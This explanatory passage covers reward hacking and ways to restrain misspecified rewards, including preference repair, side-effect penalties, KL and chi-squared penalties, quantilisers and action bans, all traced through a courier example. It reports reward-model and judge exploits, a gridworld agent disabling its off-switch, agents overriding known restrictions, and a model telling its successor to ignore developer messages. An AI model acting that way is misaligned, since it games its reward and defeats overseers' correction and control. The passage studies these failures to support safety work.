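People compare trajectories from the two policies, and training fits g to their choices. When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, training can correct the ranking by raising the better trajectory's score or lowering the worse one's. The method favours lowering the worse one's score, because most known cases of reward hacking involve a proxy that scores bad behaviour too highly. It also discourages changes where the proxy already ranks a pair correctly. Both effects weaken as training continues, in case overly high scores are not the problem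 with this proxy.

Suppose the reference policy takes the road and the courier's optimised policy goes through the garden. People prefer the road, so g lowers the garden's score until it falls below 8. The next optimised policy takes the road, which completes the repair.

The same reasoning explains why the final policy is guaranteed to be at least as good as the reference policy. If the optimised policy stays the same after an update, the data already include comparisons between it and the reference policy. If people had judged the reference policy to be better, the repaired reward would also rank it higher, and the optimised policy could not be optimal. This argument assumes that people compare every pair of possible trajectories without error, and that the repaired reward fits all their choices.

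The experiments used noisier preferences, which a program generated from the true reward. They covered traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and a small gridworld where an agent waters tomatoes. The original pandemic proxy ignored political costs and led to a policy that kept strict restrictions even when infections were low. In all four settings, the repaired reward led to a better policy than the reference policy, and the method matched or beat every alternative tested. One alternative also learned a correction, but it chose comparisons by disagreement and did not use the reference policy. It did worse even with many comparisons, so the reference policy seems to be an important part of the method.

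A repaired reward can still have flaws. When the researchers optimised the repaired glucose reward for longer, performance eventually fell. The courier example suggests one way this can happen. A penalty of 8 lowers the garden's reward to 2, compared with 8 for the road. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts a 78% chance that people choose the road in all 100 comparisons. With a penalty of 20, that result is almost certain. A hundred unanimous choices therefore barely distinguish the two penalties, but when the road closes, a penalty of 8 still leaves the garden ahead of the depot.

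The method works only if the agent reveals the flaw and a person notices it. Letting the courier cross a garden first does no harm in a simulator, but outside one, the repair comes too late if the harm can't be undone. An agent that can plan might also carry out a disastrous plan it has never tried before, including one that stops its designers from changing the reward. Updating a proxy at intervals, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose, has the same weakness.

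### Rewards from written principles

A designer who never thought of gardens might still have written "do not damage other people's property". A language model given this principle can apply it to a garden without any labelled examples, because it has already learned that flower beds usually belong to somebody and that wheels crush flowers.

Anthropic popularised this approach in 2022 as constitutional AI. A language model reads a principle and two answers to a prompt, and picks the one that fits the principle better. Developers then train a reward model on these choices, as they would on human comparisons. This makes comparisons much cheaper, but the reward model still has to extrapolate to behaviour they don't cover. Developers can avoid this by having the language model judge each piece of behaviour directly during training, which takes more computation.

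Some evidence suggests that a general language model can detect faults that a reward model misses. Beigi and colleagues collected 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits that their reward model scored almost equally, at 0.91 and 0.89 on average. GPT-4, given only the text, scored the genuine answers at 0.78 and the exploits at 0.34. The auditor separated them more clearly, at 0.89 and 0.21, but it had been trained on exploits of these kinds.

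The attacks by Bukharin and colleagues allow a comparison with human judgement. The table gives the share of cases in which each judge agreed that the attacker's answer, which the reward model preferred, was worse than the alternative.

| Reward model under attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
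| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The judges mostly came close to the human figures, but Llama 405B missed most of the bad answers in the second row. Bukharin and colleagues note that the attacker's answers may fool a judge as well as the reward model. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which adding the word "Solution", or just a colon, led language-model judges to give high scores regardless of quality. They also cite studies which found that changing the order of two answers could change the verdict.

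These tests are only indirect evidence about written principles because they mostly concern poor answers, not harmful acts. Dragan's example is more relevant. A model rejected a harmful plan only when it had to explain its answer, which suggests that a judge needs the chance to reason. But a judge is another proxy, so training a policy on its verdicts rewards whatever gets a favourable verdict. This training can go too far, as it did with the evaluators of mathematics problems.

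Even a perfectly reliable judge can apply a principle only to what it sees. If it sees only a log entry, "delivered in four minutes", it cannot object to any damage the courier caused. The principle also has to cover the harm. A rule about property protects gardens and allotments, but not the children in a school playground that the courier crosses at break time. A broader principle, such as "do nothing that the people affected would reasonably object to", covers the children too, but the judge must then work out what people would object to and how to weigh their objections against an urgent delivery of medicine.

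## Limits that do not depend on a list of harms

Written principles, comparisons and penalties protect only what they cover. Designers can instead accept that the reward is incomplete and restrain the agent by penalising it for changing its surroundings, keeping it close to behaviour they already trust, or removing some of its options. These restraints can prevent harms that nobody thought of, but they also block some useful behaviour.

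### Penalising change in general

A courier can lose reward for crushing flowers even if its designers never thought of flowers, provided that they penalise actions that close off possibilities. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* does this by counting the states that the agent can still reach. In the simplest version, R(x; y) is 1 if the agent can get from state x to state y, and 0 if it can't. The penalty for being in state s instead of a baseline state b is

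d(s; b) = average over all states y of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

and the agent trains on the ordinary reward minus λ · d.

Suppose the courier's town has four gardens, each either intact or ruined for good, which makes 16 combinations. All 16 are reachable at first, but only eight remain reachable once the courier ruins a garden, so d is 8/16, or 0.5. The short cut earns 2 more than the road, so any λ above 4 keeps the courier out of the gardens.

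The researchers tried this penalty on the gridworld puzzle where the quickest route pushes a box into a corner for good. Their agent took that route without a penalty, but with relative reachability it took the longer route and came close to the best possible hidden score. A simpler penalty for making the starting state unreachable failed because moving the box in any direction incurred the full penalty. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight strengths and kept the one with the best hidden score, which designers can't do when they don't know the true reward.

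Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in what the agent could achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions. The agent doesn't pursue these, but it loses reward for changing how well it could pursue them. If Qᵢ(s, a) is the most it could earn on auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing, the agent trains on

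R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The auxiliary rewards can be random, because an action such as wedging a crate in a corner changes how well the agent could do under many different reward functions. Five random functions were enough in the gridworld with the crate.

In another gridworld, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables an off-switch. An agent penalised by relative reachability disabled the switch, because staying on makes no states unreachable. The agent with attainable utility preservation left the switch alone, because its penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, and avoiding shutdown is a large gain. But this agent planned ahead with a perfect model of its surroundings, and a version that learned by trial and error disabled the switch.

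### Objections to side-effect penalties

The results depend heavily on the baseline. If the penalty compares the present with the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that people make. In a gridworld sushi restaurant, such an agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. A courier with this baseline might stop a gardener from picking flowers.

Comparing the present with a world where the agent never acted avoids this problem but creates another. An agent earned reward for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, then put it back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment prevented both problems in the tests. However, this comparison gives little protection where doing nothing is dangerous. If a driverless car did nothing on a winding road, it would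 crash and spill any coffee inside, so it would incur no penalty for spilling coffee over its seats while driving.

Side-effect penalties also discourage changes that people want. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer earn auxiliary reward. Finishing therefore earned a reward of 1 but incurred a penalty of λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task. Penalising gains in ability makes it even harder for an agent to build or repair something useful.

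Other harms don't reduce the set of states the agent can reach. If the courier drives through a school playground at break time and frightens the children, it can still reach every state it could reach before. The simple version of relative reachability does not penalise any change that the agent can reverse. A discounted version, which also counts how long each state takes to reach, does penalise reversible changes, but only those that make other states slower to reach.

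Counting states also ignores how much people value them. If a storm has already ruined one of the four gardens, ruining another reduces the reachable combinations from eight to four, so d is only 0.25. A λ of 5 would have protected the first garden but doesn't protect the second, although its owner may value it just as much. Designers could give more weight to states that people care about, but they would need to know which states those are.

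Nobody can list every state of a conversation or a computer network, so language-model agents need a different measure. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the auxiliary rewards with scores from several overseers. They report far fewer ethical violations in text-based games, with little loss of reward.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers of language models more often use the KL penalty, under which the best policy, as before, satisfies

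π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose the courier's reference policy takes the road on 99% of trips and the garden on 1%. The reward is 8 for the road and 10 for the garden, so after training the odds of taking the garden are (0.01/0.99) · exp(2/β).

| β | Trips through the garden | True return |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 7.82 |
| 1 | 7% | 6.75 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 1.60 |
| 0.2 | 99.6% | −9.92 |

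A policy that always takes the short cut through the garden has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, from this reference policy. At β = 1 the penalty is therefore about 4.6, more than twice the gain from the short cut. At β = 0.2 the penalty is only about 0.9.

The right β depends on how much more reward the harmful action earns than the alternative. Suppose roadworks close the road, and the reference policy then stays in the depot 99% of the time and crosses the garden 1% of the time. Crossing the garden earns 10 more than the alternative instead of 2 more, so even at β = 1 the courier crosses it on 99.6% of trips. Designers who chose β based on ordinary days would have no warning of this.

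In this example, any training makes the courier worse because the reference policy is already nearly perfect. Designers usually start with a policy that has more room for improvement. Marklund and colleagues showed that, from such a starting point, limited optimisation of even a poor proxy can help.

### When reward errors are heavy-tailed

The courier's proxy is never wrong by more than 20. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers reward models that are occasionally wrong by enormous amounts. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The paper proves that if proxy returns under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, then for any target return and any limit on KL divergence above zero, some policy reaches that target on average while staying within the limit.

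Such a policy moves a tiny amount of probability to extreme outputs. Suppose the chance that an output of the reference policy scores above t is 1/t², so that one in a trillion scores above a million. A policy that produces these outputs once in 10,000 attempts raises its average score by at least 100, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.0001 · ln(10⁸), or 0.002. If the distribution were not heavy-tailed, with a chance of e^(−t) of exceeding t, the same shift would produce a KL divergence of about 100.

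If true returns are light-tailed, a policy with such a small KL divergence has almost the same average true return as the reference policy, despite its huge proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The name is a little misleading, because a policy that is no better than the reference policy need not do any damage. But if harms are heavy-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence can still cause an enormous expected loss.

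Light-tailed errors are less dangerous because limiting the KL divergence then also limits the proxy return. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are also independent of the true return, and the true return has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty far enough raises the true return to any desired level. Unpenalised harm violates the independence condition. The courier's proxy overrates the garden by exactly the damage it omits, so its error is largest where the true return is lowest.

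The researchers also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They then searched for text that the larger model would rate highly. Producing the highest-rated text they found in 1% of outputs would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13.

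Later searches have found larger errors, such as the nonsense that outscored GPT-5's answers, though a KL penalty makes such text unlikely. Designers can also rule out heavy tails by putting upper and lower limits on the reward. Such limits wouldn't protect the garden, since the courier crosses it on 99.6% of trips even when the rewards are just 8 and 10.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues also derived a guarantee from the correlation between proxy and true rewards under the reference policy. Let ρ be this correlation, and let σ_true and σ_proxy be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. For a policy that never does anything the reference policy never does,

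(gain in true return)/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) · [(gain in proxy return)/σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between two policies. To calculate it, one squares the probability of each behaviour under the new policy, divides by its probability under the reference policy, adds up the results and subtracts 1. It grows much faster than KL divergence when the new policy adopts behaviour that was rare under the reference policy. For a courier that switches from taking the garden on 1% of trips to always taking it, the KL divergence is 4.6 and χ² is 99.

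Suppose the courier's reference policy takes the road on 49% of trips and the garden on 1%, and stays in the depot on the rest. The correlation ρ is then about 0.88. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend maximising the proxy return minus σ_proxy · √(1 − ρ²) · √χ². The policy that does this takes the road on 97% of trips and the garden on 3%, which raises the true return from 3.8 to about 7.5.

The guarantee doesn't cover the earlier reference policy, which takes the road on 99% of trips and the garden on 1%. The proxy ranks these two routes in the wrong order, so the correlation ρ is −1. Designers also can't calculate ρ exactly without knowing the true reward.

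Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing how often policies visit each state as well as how they act there. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step acted much like the reference policy, but over time the patients' glucose moved far outside the healthy range. The table gives the true reward for this simulation and for a language model trained on a learned reward.

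| Training | Glucose control (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without restraint | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −47.6 | same as for actions |
| True reward | −43.4 | – |

In the glucose task, penalties on actions prevented the disaster but did no better than the reference policy. The penalty on states and actions performed almost as well as training on the true reward. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer, but they are likely to differ for language-model agents that take many steps.

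On the language model task, the χ² penalty did only slightly better than the KL penalty, and the difference was smaller than the variation between KL training runs. That task used a larger reward model in place of the true reward. The researchers reported each method at the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, so these figures show what the penalties can achieve when tuned well.

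### Quantilisers

An agent can also limit how far it departs from a reference policy without adding a penalty to its reward. Jessica Taylor's quantiliser, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced, ranks the reference policy's possible actions by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random. With q = 1 it imitates the reference policy, and as q approaches 0 it picks the highest-scoring action that the reference policy might take. Taylor motivated the design with the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, which might crash the market if it simply maximised profit.

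The quantiliser discards the lower-scoring actions and scales up the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1. This multiplies each probability by at most 1/q. If D(a) is the probability of an action under the reference policy, Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser, and c(a) ≥ 0 the harm it does, then

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

The quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the reference policy. The designers don't need to know what the harm is, only that the reference policy does little of it.

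In the earlier example, the reference policy takes the garden on 1% of trips. Each crossing does damage worth 20, so the expected harm is 0.2 per trip. The top tenth of its trips by proxy reward consists of all the garden trips and some of the road trips. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 therefore takes the garden on 10% of trips, for an expected harm of 2 and a true return of 6.2. This is the most harm the bound allows, because the harmful action also has the highest proxy reward.

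The bound doesn't depend on how high the reward model scores the garden. When roadworks close the road, the same quantiliser still crosses the garden on only 10% of trips, compared with 99.6% under the KL penalty with β = 1. The share would still be 10% if the score were a million, so the bound holds even when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee is useful. If everything the proxy leaves out is harmful, the quantiliser's true return is at least its proxy return minus k/q, where k is the reference policy's average unpenalised harm. Like worst-case planning, this bound assumes the worst harm consistent with k. No other policy with the same limit on how far it can raise any probability above the reference policy's can guarantee a higher true return.

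The guarantee no longer holds if the proxy also leaves out benefits of unlimited size. If a reference policy's large harms and benefits cancel out, their average is close to zero, but choosing the policy's highest-scoring actions may keep the harms and lose the benefits. In that case, only exact imitation of the reference policy has any guarantee.

Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, using demonstrations by human players. In one task, a hopping robot had to keep moving forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In all three tasks, the quantilisers earned more true reward than an agent trained to maximise the proxy. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including the only one where the guarantee applied. One possible reason for the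 worse results is that these quantilisers only approximated the policy in the theorem, because they were neural networks trained to copy the best demonstrations.

Repeated decisions can also weaken the protection. Suppose a lawn recovers from one or two crossings but dies if the courier crosses it three days in a row. The reference policy has a one-in-a-million chance of doing this over any three days. A courier that applies q = 0.1 separately each day has a one-in-a-thousand chance, a thousandfold increase instead of a tenfold one. Applying q to the plan for all three days restores the original bound, but the agent then has to rank whole plans, which is much harder.

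Best-of-N sampling gives language models a similar limit. The model can return an answer only if it is among the N sampled, so the answer's probability rises by at most a factor of N. If the reference policy goes through the garden on 1% of trips, a courier that sampled ten trips from it and chose the highest-scoring one would go through the garden 9.6% of the time. With N = 512, a harmful answer that the model gives once in 100,000 attempts could appear about 0.5% of the time.

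### Removing options

If the reference policy gives an action a probability of exactly zero, a policy built with the KL formula or a quantiliser will never select it, however high its reward. A neural network's probabilities never quite reach zero, so designers have to prevent the action by other means, such as locking a gate, withholding a password or requiring a person to approve each payment.

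Baum and colleagues recommend this for rules that no gain should outweigh. Organisations already do the same with people when they restrict access to files or require two employees to authorise a transaction. Neither the agent's reward nor its ability to tell whether anyone is watching then matters for that action.

The main difficulty is that designers have to specify the action in advance. Designers who want Baum and colleagues' email agent to keep messages confidential can disable forwarding, but the agent can still quote or paraphrase a message. They could withhold the messages from the agent, but it might then be unable to negotiate. A complete ban also rules out justified exceptions, such as passing on a message that reveals a threat to someone's safety.

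The designers can avoid listing harms by listing permitted actions instead. A courier that can drive only on approved roads stays out of gardens, allotments and playgrounds, even if nobody listed them. It can still do harm on an approved road, for example by hitting a cat, and it can't use a new path until somebody approves it.

An agent can still do what it has been told not to do. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, agents overrode a restriction they knew about. Agents can also change the instructions that guide their later work. Baum and colleagues cite an unreleased OpenAI model that summarised long tasks so that it could continue them. It occasionally wrote in these summaries that its successor should ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found no sign that this earned more reward and suspected a bug. A restriction is more dependable when software outside the agent's control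 enforces it.

### What each restraint gives up

Suppose a new cycle path opens that is as quick as the garden route and harms nobody. The table shows how often the courier would take each of three short cuts if it were the only alternative to the road. Each earns a proxy reward of 10, and the reference policy takes it on 1% of trips. The side-effect penalty is the simple version of relative reachability, with λ high enough to protect the garden.

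| Restraint | Garden | Playground at break time | Cycle path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Side-effect penalty | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Ban on known gardens | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Approved roads only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The side-effect penalty allows the cycle path because using it changes nothing permanently, but it allows the playground for the same reason. The KL penalty and the quantiliser treat all three short cuts alike, because they depend only on how often the reference policy takes each one and on its score. Neither eliminates a harm that the reference policy sometimes does, and both lose most of the benefit of the cycle path.

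Designers who want the courier to use the cycle path can add it to the approved roads, or add trips along it to the demonstrations the reference policy learns from. Either way, they have to identify acceptable behaviour instead of harmful behaviour. This is often easier, because they can observe what careful drivers do, but the courier then has little chance of discovering a good route that no careful driver has tried.
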